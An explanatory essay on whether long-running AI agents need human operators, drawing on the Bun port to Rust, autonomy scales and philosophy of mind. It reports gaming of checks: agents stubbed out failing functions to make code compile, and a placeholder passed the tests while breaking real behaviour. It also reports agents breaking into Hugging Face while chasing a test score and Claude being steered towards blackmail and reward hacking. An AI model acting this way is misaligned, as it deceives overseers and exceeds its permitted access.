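# Do autonomous AI systems pursuing long-term goals still need human operators?

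## What it means for an AI system to need a human operator

An AI agent is a system that chooses and takes a series of actions to reach a goal, usually through software tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies now leave agents working for hours or days with little human attention, especially on programming. People disagree about whether such agents still need a human operator, meaning a person who directs, approves, watches or can stop the system while it runs. Some think they always will, because machines have no inner life or because every "unmanned" system in fact depends on people. Others think it depends on how reliable the agent is, what it could damage and whether human supervision works. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "need" and "operator" to mean different things.

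### The Bun rewrite

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026 he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) counted 535,496 lines of code to translate. With AI agents, the work took 11 days, though he thought three engineers would have needed about a year.

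The agents ran in about 50 workflows of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Each workflow was a loop in which one copy of the Claude model wrote or repaired a piece of code, two others checked it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The two checkers saw only the change, not the first copy's reasoning. At the peak, 64 copies ran at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

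Before any of the new code existed, Sumner chose Rust, decided to port everything at once instead of piece by piece, and decided that the result should look like a mechanical transcription of the original. He spent about three hours talking with Claude about how Zig patterns map onto Rust, read over the resulting guide, and tried the procedure on three files before starting it on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output looking for problems, and when he found one, he had Claude change the instructions in the loop. At the end he checked that the test suite was actually running and skipping nothing, tried some commands on his own machine, and merged the Rust code, making it the main version of Bun.

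Sumner did not translate the code himself or approve the changes one by one. His policy was to repair the loop and leave the code to the agents, and other copies of Claude checked each change before it entered the project's history. He read a lot of the new code next to the old, but he is very unlikely to have read all of it. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, so he would have had to read about 3,800 lines an hour for 11 days without sleep.

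Sumner has an interest in this account because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. One small point has outside confirmation. Willison (2026), a software developer, found a Bun version number newer than the latest full release in his own copy of Claude Code, which fits Sumner's statement that Anthropic already ships the Rust version to its customers.

### Five human roles

A person can set a system's goal, approve its actions, watch it, rescue it when it gets stuck, and answer for the result. Sumner did all five, but in very unequal amounts. He set the goal and watched for most of the 11 days. The only approval that counted was the merge.

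The agents needed rescue about two minutes after the main run started, because they were sharing one copy of the project and some issued commands that set aside or wiped out the others' unfinished work. Sumner had Claude change the instructions to forbid those commands, and the run resumed. Later the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Sumner also answered for the result. The code rewrite introduced 19 known regressions (faults that the old version did not have). In an account of the project, Sumner lists the causes of several, says that all 19 now have fixes, and asks users to report more.

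Two of these roles fall outside the run: someone sets the goal before it starts, and someone answers for the result after it ends. An agent can therefore have people in both roles and still work with no operator during the run. Evidence that there is always "someone behind the machine" may show only that people fill these two roles.

In practice, one person often holds several roles that nobody has specified. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user of an agent pursues a goal of their own while also granting permissions, checking accuracy and trying to foresee consequences. They trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three traditions in which the human had different jobs: preventing harm in aviation, authorising serious actions in the debate on autonomous weapons, and supplying training feedback in machine learning. The law review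 article *Humans in the Loop* (2023) makes the related complaint that policymakers carelessly put a person into a process when they regulate. It proposes regulating the whole system of person and machine, starting by choosing among the many roles the person might play.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined three terms for human involvement in the use of weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without human input. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) applies the same terms to automated processes in general. For AI agents, the terms mean, respectively, that a person approves each action, that a person watches and can intervene, or that no person takes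 part while the system runs.

The word "autonomous" does not match these terms. In a later briefing paper, Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the US Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons both with and without a human supervisor. Two people can therefore disagree about whether autonomous weapons have operators, and each can be right about some of the weapons the term covers.

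*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises a taxonomy by Baum and Laux that distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop. A person in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process produces nothing without their contribution. A person on the loop is corrective, meaning that they are outside the normal process but can block or change its output. If Sumner had walked away in the first week, the agents would have kept committing code, well or badly, but the merge would never have happened. He was therefore on the loop for thousands of commits and in the loop for one decision, whether to merge. The phrases describe a person's relation to a particular action, so one project can contain all three.

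"On the loop" also covers a wide range of arrangements. Baum and Laux distinguish synchronous oversight, where someone watches in real time and can intervene at once, from asynchronous oversight, where someone reviews logs or audits from time to time and cannot stop an action that has already finished. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) adds that a person on the loop steps in on their own judgement, without waiting for the system to ask. Intervention therefore depends on that person noticing a problem.

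### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have for decades graded autonomy, meaning how much a system decides and does without a person's involvement. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled arms on underwater vehicles, sets out ten levels. At level 1, the person does the whole job up to the point of execution. At level 5, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves, which puts the person "in" the loop. At level 6, the computer picks an action and informs the person in time to stop it, which puts the person "on" the loop. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job, does it, and decides whether to tell anyone.

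*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for present-day agents by the role that remains for the user. For each level, it describes how the same agent, with the same model and tools, would handle a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and leads the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
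| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, takes some of the tasks, can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on plan and drafts; can pause the agent but not take control |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, signs off on serious steps, otherwise stays out |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log; has only an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues define "operator" more narrowly than usual. If an operator is anyone who directs, approves, watches or can stop the system, every row of the table has one, including the last. But they also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so heavy user involvement does not guarantee that a human is taking part. For example, every one of the Bun commits had reviewers, but the reviewers were copies of Claude.

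Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if its developers make it ask before each step, and a weak one can have a lot, so a high level of autonomy doesn't show that an agent is capable. It doesn't show that an agent is dangerous either. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that works through sums all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) draws the practical consequence that developers can decide whether someone has to approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself, so requiring approval to delete a database doesn't make the deletion reversible.

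A single grade also combines functions that can be automated to completely different degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the Bun port, the machines did nearly all of the gathering (running the compiler and sorting its errors by file) and carrying out. Sumner chose the strategy, and Claude made thousands of small decisions. The project as a whole doesn't fit any one level of the five-level scale. Sumner planned like a level 1 user and approved the merge like a level 4 user. For most individual commits he was closer to level 5, except that he could rewrite the agents' instructions whenever he liked.

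Shneiderman (2020) also objects to the single line, because it implies that more automation means less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for high levels of both. Bun is decent evidence that this is possible. It is harder to say how much control Sumner had, because he could change anything but only if he noticed that it needed changing, and he, the reviewing agents and the tests all missed 19 regressions.

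### Three senses of "need"

The claim that autonomous agents still require an operator can be conceptual, practical or moral. The conceptual claim is that nothing really acts without an operator, so an agent without one is a contradiction. The practical claim is that an unsupervised agent would fail or do harm. The moral claim is that a person ought to make certain decisions, or answer for them, however well the machine performs.

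Evidence for one of these claims mostly doesn't support the others. The conceptual claim depends on what "acting" means and on whether a person contributes to every action, so no record of crashes or successes will settle it. Feng and colleagues cite a common robotics definition of autonomy as the ability to operate for a long period without a human operator. Anyone who accepts that definition, and accepts that some machine meets it, has already rejected the conceptual claim, so its defenders have to dispute the definition.

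Testing the practical claim requires trials, and Feng and colleagues propose one called an assisted evaluation. The tester sets a success threshold and runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If the agent falls short, a standby user starts answering requests for approval, then giving advice, then sharing the work, until the agent reaches the threshold. The least involvement that gets it there is a measure of its need for an operator. This is a good definition of practical need, but it holds only for those tasks and that threshold, and it leaves out any damage done in failed runs. The Bun case gives weaker evidence than such a trial would. Sumner clearly helped, but he describes no second run without a supervisor, so nobody can say how far the agents would have got alone.

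The evidence for the moral claim consists of arguments about rights, duties and responsibility, along with the law. Test results matter only marginally, for instance if they show that the human makes much worse decisions than the AI system.

Each claim can be true while the other two are false. When Bun's agents began wiping out each other's work, they had a practical need for a human to rescue them. But they were acting without Sumner, and no one has a moral right to a human choice of file-handling commands. Software that set prison sentences as accurately and consistently as the best judges, and ran for years without a fault, would have no practical need of a supervisor, yet many people would say that a defendant has a claim to a human judge. The conceptual claim can also be true alone, if someone defines action so that only persons act. A thermostat then merely carries out the householder's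 action and always has an "operator", even when the householder is abroad for a month. The house still stays warm, and nobody has a duty to decide each time the boiler comes on.

### What makes a goal long-horizon

Long-horizon goals are the hardest test of the practical claim. Such a goal takes many dependent steps over hours, days or longer, and the agent chooses the intermediate steps. Researchers measure the length of the tasks agents can complete by how long those tasks take skilled humans, but duration alone does not make a goal long-horizon. The calculator agent can run for a month without having a long-horizon goal, because a mistake in one sum does not affect the next.

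In the Bun port, the steps did depend on each other. Sumner wanted to split the new code into about 100 separate units, but he hadn't prepared enough, and the units referred to each other in circles. The agents had to work out where the tangled code belonged and move it before the compiler could get further and report about 16,000 more errors.

Sumner set the main stages, and the agents filled in the sub-goals, not always as he intended. When he asked them to get all the units to compile, Claude took this to include replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which does make code compile. Nobody had asked for stand-ins or thought to forbid them. Sumner then added a rule telling the reviewing agents to reject code whose workarounds needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Mitchell and colleagues regard unforeseen behaviour like this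 as a general feature of agents, because people build them to work without step-by-step instructions and so can't list in advance everything they might do.

Feedback on a long-term goal also tends to come late. When the agents finished their first draft of Bun, none of it worked yet. One agent had left a placeholder value of 64 in the code for storing file names, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real figure, but no later phase did. The code compiled and passed the full test suite, and Sumner merged it. The placeholder had reduced the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and the problem came to light when real projects reached that limit. Bun was an easy case in this respect because it already had more than a million automatic checks. An agent running a marketing campaign or a research programme has no comparable way to find out on the second day that the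 first day's work went wrong.

The number of actions is another obstacle to human approval. In the busiest hour of the port, the agents made 695 commits, about one every five seconds. A person who had to approve each of them would have either slowed the project to a human pace or stopped reading what they approved, a common habit that Mitchell and colleagues report is called "approval fatigue". Sumner instead left the commits to the reviewing agents and focused on the loop that produced the commits.

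## Whether pursuing a goal requires an inner life

One common argument for the conceptual claim, that nothing really acts without an operator, starts from something machines seem to lack. A person who sets out to finish a job usually wants to finish it, understands what it is for and minds if it goes badly. If an AI agent has no such inner life, then whatever it seems to be pursuing must really be some person's goal. The argument has four steps:

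1. Machines have no inner life.
2. Only a being with an inner life has goals of its own.
3. Anything without goals of its own acts only as someone directs it.
4. So a human operator always stands behind a machine.

People have been supplying pieces of the argument since the 1840s, but most of them stopped before the last step.

### Where the argument comes from

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In *No Ghost in the Machine*, Halpern, who joined IBM's programming research division in 1957, builds a case against thinking machines on this remark. He takes Lovelace to mean that a computer can do everything people know how to instruct it to do, and nothing else. The first part of this reading explains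 why computers keep producing impressive results, and the second leads him to think that no computer has volition or ever starts anything new.

Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in 1950 by asking how anyone can be certain that their own original work didn't grow from a seed that a teacher planted. He also said that machines often surprised him, which Halpern dismisses because conjurors surprise people too. Halpern finds machine learning harder to dismiss. He describes a program that learns to recognise cats from thousands of pictures without being told how. Nobody knows which features it uses, and it might be relying on a single pixel in the corner. He expects researchers to work out how such programs work, and everyone then to see them as ordinary software. That may happen, but the program already does a job that its makers didn't know how to specify. Lovelace's "only" still holds if "ordering"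 a machine to do something includes telling it to learn how, but it then rules out much less than it seems to.

In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle argued that any meaning in a computer's symbols comes from the people who program and use it. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese characters and English rules for matching one string of characters to another. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, though he knows no Chinese. Searle thought that a computer running a program is in the same position. His argument was about understanding, though it is easily extended to say that a machine's goals come from people too. He allowed that the answers could be perfect, and nobody in his story has to supervise the room to keep them that way.

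*The Myth of Thinking Machines*, a written debate between Luka Zurkic and Andreas Matthias in Daily Philosophy, comes closest to the full argument. Zurkic holds that machines cannot think, feel or experience anything. From this he argues that AI always depends on human instructions and "loses its purpose" without them, because it has no intrinsic need that would make it act. He draws on the philosopher Alva Noë, who says that computers have no concerns of their own and don't actually do anything. Zurkic concludes that AI is a tool under human responsibility, but a person can be responsible for a tool that nobody is currently operating.

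Halpern accepts most of the argument but rejects its conclusion. He thinks a person always makes the decision, but that this person may be the designer, working calmly beforehand, instead of an operator at the moment of use. For a missile defence system, he says, no user could improve on the design during battle, so the designers' decisions have to stand. For a drone aimed at a terrorist leader, he wants the user in control until the last second, because the decision depends on details nobody can foresee. He bases these answers on practical differences between the two weapons, which would not matter if every machine logically had to have an operator.

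In Mind Matters' *Computer Prof*, the computer engineer Robert J. Marks says that AI will never understand what the number six is. He also says that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was only following faulty programming that ranked the mission above the astronauts' lives. He therefore warns against putting AI in charge of everything without human oversight. Marks evidently thinks that a machine with no understanding could run without an overseer, though badly, since he would have little reason to warn against something impossible.

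Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, holds a similar position. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, calls AI systems "internally hollow", without underlying motivations, and says they accomplish goals that humans set and must stay that way. Earlier, Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, asked for "subordinate, controllable AI" with real restrictions on its autonomy. In a BBC interview covered in Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman*, he warned against developing systems that create their own objectives, earn money and own assets. He wants humans to stay in control but thinks companies might build dangerous machines with their own objectives, and he doesn't say that such machines would have to become conscious first.

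Suleyman has a commercial interest in this debate. His 2026 essay mostly criticizes Anthropic, and the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026) points out that Anthropic is both a competitor and a major supplier of Microsoft. This is a reason to treat his claims about Anthropic with care, but it has little bearing on whether machines can have goals.

### Whether machines have an inner life

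Today's machines may well have no inner life, but nobody can show it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes one of the more detailed cases that they have none in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which attacks the assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. The same software can run on many different computers, but a brain's program can't be cleanly separated from its material. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear away metabolic waste, so a silicon part could not replace one perfectly without a metabolism of its own. Seth suggests that feelings arise from predictions the brain makes about the state of the body to keep the body alive. If so, a simulated brain would no more be conscious than a simulated rainstorm is wet. He admits that he has no conclusive argument and that most of his field disagrees with him.

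On the other side, AI Frontiers' *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (2025), by a researcher at the company AE Studio, puts the chance that leading models have some form of experience at 25% to 35%. It cites experiments from several laboratories. When Anthropic's researchers planted a concept such as "bread" in a model's internal activity, the model sometimes reported an intrusive thought before it had written anything about bread. In a simple points game, several models gave up points to avoid options described as painful, and gave up more when the pain was described as more intense. AE Studio found that a model claimed to be conscious 96% of the time when researchers suppressed the parts of its processing linked to deception, and 16% of the time when they amplified them. This result would be surprising if such claims were just an act, because suppressing deception should then make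 them less common.

Suleyman objects that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, so when Claude expresses the same uncertainty, it is not evidence of anything. This is a good objection to relying on what models say about themselves. It is weaker against the experiments with planted concepts, because the researchers knew what they had planted and could check the model's report against it. But a system could presumably detect a disturbance in its own processing without feeling anything, as a car does when it turns on the engine warning light.

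The philosopher David Chalmers has surveyed the available tests for consciousness. He concludes that none can settle whether an AI is conscious and that the current evidence is weak in both directions, according to a summary by Will, Mitch and colleagues in the Digital Minds Newsletter. Pope Leo XIV is more certain, and in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* he denies that AI systems have experience or a moral conscience. Even Suleyman says he would change his mind if new evidence emerged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026).

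Anyone who argues that AI systems need operators because they lack an inner life is relying on a claim that nobody can check. We can still assess the rest of the argument by assuming that no machine has an inner life or ever will.

### A thermostat, a chess program and a planning agent

"Goals of its own" can mean two things. A system has a felt goal if the goal matters to it, so that it feels satisfied on reaching the goal and frustrated on missing it. A goal can also be a system's own in the sense that it guides the system's behaviour, so that the system picks actions that lead towards the goal and picks different ones when something gets in the way. Only a being with an inner life can have felt goals, more or less by definition, but people can find out whether a machine's behaviour follows a goal by watching it.

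In his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer can work from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or from the assumption that it is a rational agent. To use the third method, which Dennett called the intentional stance, the observer decides what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and expects it to do whatever would get it what it wants. Dennett argued that if this stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover.

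A thermostat barely counts as pursuing a goal. Saying that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" the room is at 18 correctly predicts that it will turn on the boiler, but a description of the temperature sensor and the switch is just as short and predicts just as well. The thermostat can also do only one thing, so if someone leaves a window open in January, it will run the boiler all night.

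IBM's Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a better candidate. Halpern says that it didn't play chess at all, because chess tests human memory, concentration and stamina, and the machine did without these by analysing every position from scratch at enormous speed. He is right that it worked very differently from a person. But to predict its next move, an opponent had to work out which move would do most to win the game, and its circuit diagrams would not have helped. Its programmers, who could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, were not choosing the moves.

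Seth's point that a simulated storm gets no one wet doesn't help Halpern here, because simulating an activity sometimes amounts to doing it. A checkmate that a computer calculates is still a checkmate. The same is true of much of the work people give to agents, such as paying an invoice, since the supplier receives the money.

Deep Blue's goal was confined to chess, and its programmers had fixed what counted as winning. A planning agent works in less clearly defined settings and sets many of its own intermediate goals. When Sumner asked for all the units of the Bun port to compile, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner didn't want stand-ins, so an observer who tried to predict this from his wishes would have been wrong, while one who asked what would get the code to compile soonest might have been right. This sub-goal, which no person held, shaped what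 the agents did for hours.

Developers mean agents to choose their own sub-goals, although they would prefer better ones. Suleyman (2025), in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, observes that an agent is less useful the more of its sub-goals someone has to specify, so a useful agent breaks an ambiguous goal into smaller pieces and reacts to obstacles. He also imagines training a system on several complex rewards, such as one for satisfying its curiosity, and asks how a casual observer could tell the resulting behaviour from real inner motivation, which he thinks it would only imitate. Someone who only wants to predict what the system will do next doesn't need to know whether its motivation is real.

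Searle would say that autonomous AI systems only behave as if they had goals. Dennett would say that having a goal is just behaving that way, richly and reliably enough. Whoever is right, the agent takes the same actions, so the answer doesn't affect whether it needs an operator. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Suppose someone examines a program and predicts that, when run, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race. Learning that the program will also be conscious would not change that prediction. Russell concludes that what matters about a machine with an objective is its competence, not its consciousness.

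People who doubt or deny that machines are conscious can still accept that machines pursue goals. Seth doubts that today's AI has an inner life but grants it some form of intelligence, which he defines as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means. In his view, intelligence concerns what a system does, while consciousness concerns what it is like to be that system. The historian Yuval Noah Harari denies outright that today's AI has an inner life, yet he describes it as solving problems. In a 2023 talk quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he said that humans solve problems through their feelings, whereas AI solves them without relying on feelings at all.

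If a goal is a system's own only when nobody else supplied it, then an inner life doesn't determine whether a system has its own goals. Matthias replies to Zurkic that soldiers, police officers and most employees also act because a superior told them to, not because of an intrinsic need. An accountant with a rich inner life may have no wish to reconcile the March accounts. The self-directing systems that Suleyman warns against would choose some of their own objectives, whether or not they were conscious.

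Goals can guide the behaviour of a system that has no inner life, although only a being with an inner life has felt goals. Anyone who argues on this basis that AI systems need an operator must therefore rely on felt goals, and show that a machine without them can act only under someone's direction.

### A direction given once

"Acts only as someone directs it" can mean that someone is directing the machine now, or that someone directed it at some point. If a man sets his alarm clock for seven and dies in the night, the alarm still rings. He directed it, in a sense, but he isn't operating it when it rings.

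Halpern concedes that the programmer whose code causes a robot to kill someone may be long gone, and may even be impossible to identify. His purpose is to show that the robot didn't decide anything. But a programmer who has died or left the company can't watch the robot or stop it, so he isn't its operator. If a missing programmer is enough to satisfy the claim that a human always stands behind the machine, the claim can be true even when nobody is there to operate it.

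Halpern's account of a US Senate hearing in April 1984 shows how important this question can be. The Reagan administration was studying a system of laser weapons in orbit that would disable Soviet missiles shortly after launch. Officials told the senators that the system would have to strike so quickly that the president might have to hand the decision to a computer. Senator Joseph Biden worried that a computer error might start a nuclear war. Halpern thinks both sides were confused. In his view, the president would make the decision either way, and the only question was whether he would give his orders aloud or by switching on a system that already contained them.

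Even if Halpern is right that the decision would still have been the president's, the president would have made it before the attack, without knowing anything about it. If the sensors had mistaken a satellite launch for a missile, he would have had no chance to correct them. Biden worried about whether anyone could correct a mistake in time, and that worry still applies if the computer is merely carrying out orders.

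A defender of the argument could say that an instruction stays in force like a standing order, so everything the machine does afterwards carries out the person's will. This is reasonable for a thermostat, because the householder's instruction covers nearly every case that will arise. But an instruction to pursue a long-horizon goal leaves most of the later choices open. "Port Bun to Rust", for example, doesn't specify what to do about a function that won't compile. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, though people had directed them only to score as highly as possible on a test. If acting "as someone directs" includes this break-in, it includes anything a machine does after someone switches it on. Agreeing that a human directed the agents in this sense would not settle whether any human could have stopped them.

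Zurkic is right that an agent with no needs of its own has no reason to start until someone gives it a goal, and that it will usually wait for another task when it finishes one. But that person can do this once and leave. Some goals also have no natural end. An agent told to keep a website running, for example, can continue indefinitely without a new goal.

Some people insist on an operator because they fear that companies will otherwise escape blame. Halpern worries that people will blame robots for their misdeeds instead of the robots' programmers and users. The investor Roger McNamee, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, says that AI companies are trying to evade accountability when they describe their products as "rogue" or "scheming". The suspicion is fair, but people can be held responsible for things they weren't directing at the time. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that happened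 while the owner was at work, and nobody has to pretend that the owner was holding the lead. Pretending would even help a careless owner, because the complaint is often that nobody was holding the lead.

### Two workers

A thought experiment can separate the effect of an inner life from everything that usually comes with it. Suppose a company has two clerks who pay suppliers' invoices and must decide whether one needs more supervision than the other. The first is an ordinary person. The second is what philosophers call a zombie, which behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experience. Matthias raises the same idea when he asks Zurkic whether he has ever checked that the person across the table in a coffee shop isn't one. The two clerks would do the same thing in every situation, including when they receive a forged invoice, are offered a bribe or reach the last hour of a long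 shift.

Say that each clerk gets one invoice in 400 wrong, that a wrong payment costs the company £800 on average, and that a second person checking the invoices would catch nine mistakes in ten. Checking an invoice then saves an average of £800 × 0.9 ÷ 400, or £1.80. If a check costs £1, the company should check every invoice. If it costs £3, it shouldn't. In general, checking is worthwhile when

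p × L × c > k,

where p is the chance of an error, L is the loss it would cause, c is the share of errors that a check catches in time, and k is the cost of checking. All four numbers are the same for both clerks, so the zombie needs exactly as much supervision as the conscious clerk. If the company found out one morning which clerk was which, it might rethink the Christmas party, but it would have no reason to change the checking.

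Dennett thought that the idea of a zombie was incoherent and that anything that behaved in all respects like a conscious person would be conscious. If he was right, a clerk without an inner life could not work exactly like the human clerk. But a machine that did work exactly like the human clerk would then have an inner life, so the argument for an operator would still fail, but at its first step.

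An inner life doesn't remove the need for supervision either. Hospitals supervise junior doctors, banks audit their staff and many firms require two signatures on a large payment, although the people involved are conscious. Some of this supervision exists because they are conscious, and so can be tempted or bored. A clerk with debts may be tempted to steal, and one who has checked invoices for six hours gets bored, whereas a computer, as Halpern points out, never gets bored.

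Suleyman argues that it might be impossible to control a highly capable system that believes it may be conscious and therefore thinks it has rights. His argument concerns what a machine believes about itself, not whether it is conscious. It is still awkward for anyone who thinks agents need operators because they lack an inner life, since Suleyman wants them to remain without one so that people can control them.

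### Whether experience improves judgement

The best reply is that the thought experiment stipulates that the two clerks behave identically, when in reality experience may be what makes people behave well. Someone who has been cheated may notice an invoice that doesn't feel right, and someone who would be ashamed to take a bribe refuses it even when nobody would find out. Harari says that intelligence and consciousness go together in humans, other mammals and birds. Colin Allen, who studies cognition in animals and machines, thinks there is probably a limit to how humanlike AI systems can become without a nervous system or the biochemistry of emotion (Metz, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief warns against teaching AI systems to act humanlike*). Real agents with no inner life might then do well on routine work and badly where people rely on feeling, such as in unfamiliar situations or when someone could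 get hurt.

Systems without conscious experience may make worse decisions in certain situations. Researchers can test this by comparing what agents and people do in those situations, without first finding out whether the agents are conscious. If the agents do worse, they need more supervision there, whatever the explanation. If they do as well as people, either good judgement doesn't require conscious experience or the agents have it. Whatever the result, the lack of an inner life would not itself be a reason to keep an operator.

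There is a little evidence on how emotion affects an agent's decisions. Will and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers identified 171 patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and influence what the model does. When the researchers induced the "desperate" pattern, the model more often resorted to blackmail and to reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. Inducing "calm" made such behaviour less common. The researchers don't claim that Claude feels desperate or calm. This is one company's study of its own model, but it suggests that a state can influence behaviour in some of the ways an emotion does, whether or not anyone feels it, and that this influence can be harmful.

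Matthias asked Microsoft's Copilot what it would be like to paint his bedroom walls bright red. Copilot, which has no body, replied that red might raise his heart rate and disturb his sleep, and suggested a few red pillows instead. This doesn't show much, because Copilot could have got it all from articles about interior design. But people with bodies wrote those articles, and their experience may be good enough for a question like this. Whether it would be good enough in an emergency needs to be tested.

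A conscious clerk's invoices still need checking, even if she has something to lose. Someone might also argue that she fears dismissal and prison, while a machine that feels nothing can't be punished. But her fear of being caught works only if someone might catch her.

A more serious difficulty is that employers know only how a worker has behaved so far, not how the worker would behave in every situation. Two clerks with identical records over a thousand invoices may differ on the next one, but people have a fairly good idea of how other people go wrong and much less idea of how an AI agent does. A company could therefore reasonably watch an agent more closely than a person with the same record. But the reason is that the agent is unfamiliar, so the company should be just as careful with a conscious visitor from another planet. In both cases, it could relax somewhat as it learned what kinds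 of mistakes to expect.

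## Whether moral decisions must stay with a human

A company can use error rates to decide how closely to watch its invoice clerks, but few people would rely on error rates alone to decide who may send a defendant to prison, switch off a patient's ventilator or order an air strike. On one widely held view, these decisions require moral judgement, which takes a conscience, or at least the ability to act for reasons one understands. If machines have neither, autonomous systems need a human operator to make these decisions, even where a machine would reach the same verdicts.

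### Conscience and reasons

Pope Leo XIV made the most prominent recent statement of this view in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) published in May 2026. He denied that AI systems have a moral conscience and ruled out entrusting lethal decisions to them, according to Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026). He also said that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable, so more accurate targeting would presumably not change his mind. In *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks undecided governments to consider the Vatican's position and counts 130 states in favour of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

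People who don't share Leo's theology may wonder what a conscience adds to a decision that would have been right without one. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offer a secular answer in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). Part of their answer is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) explains why. A programmer has to give a robot instructions, but however subtle they are, following them will sometimes be plainly wrong, as the philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979. A robot that can only follow instructions therefore can't exercise moral judgement.

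Philosophical Disquisitions replies that a machine could infer its own principles from a large set of examples. This was fairly speculative in 2015 but is ordinary now. Developers do train language models on written principles, but a model doesn't answer a moral question by looking it up in a list. It might still go wrong in a case unlike its examples, but so might a person, and researchers can test which errs more often.

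Purves and colleagues' other argument would apply even to a machine that always chose correctly. They describe a racist who enlists for the chance to kill people he hates, yet shoots only those whom the laws of war allow him to shoot, and a sociopath who obeys the same laws without seeing why they matter. Many people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even though a good soldier would have shot the same people. Purves and colleagues think the unease is justified, because anyone who makes a life-or-death decision should act for the reasons that make it right. A machine resembles the sociopath, since it too would follow the laws without understanding their point. The argument relies on just war theory, a tradition about when and how states may fight, which requires a right intention. Leo would also keep lethal decisions away from machines, but on rather different grounds, since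 he calls that theory outdated.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary soldiers, who will probably act for the right reasons but may act out of fear, vengeance or bigotry. On motives alone, only an ideal soldier would be preferable to the machine. This is fair about malice, but a system trained on human decisions can copy a bigot's choices without his hatred, and the people it wrongly targets are harmed just as much.

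Purves and colleagues hold that there is always a strong reason against using autonomous weapons, but they allow that other reasons could outweigh it if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, which disputes their argument, presents them as making the stronger claim that using such weapons would be impermissible even if the weapons decided as well as humans. Purves and colleagues give the example of a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. It would be choosing whom to kill without grasping any reason for the choice, but they accept that in telling the two apart it would still improve on an ordinary mine, which kills whoever steps on it.

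Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a machine couldn't act for moral reasons. She imagines a zombie that gives to charity and protects the weak but never feels sympathy or guilt, and she thinks algorithms are rather like it. If a robot offers to carry shopping for a woman who is struggling with it, then in Véliz's view it is only following an instruction. The woman's aching arms give it no reason to help, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like and doesn't care. She argues that a being that feels nothing can't value anything, because nothing matters to it. She adds that a machine without moral understanding will pursue stand-ins for morality. If its programmer tells it not to make people cry, it will refuse to vaccinate children, and after the programmer adds an exception for vaccines, the rule will fail in some other case.

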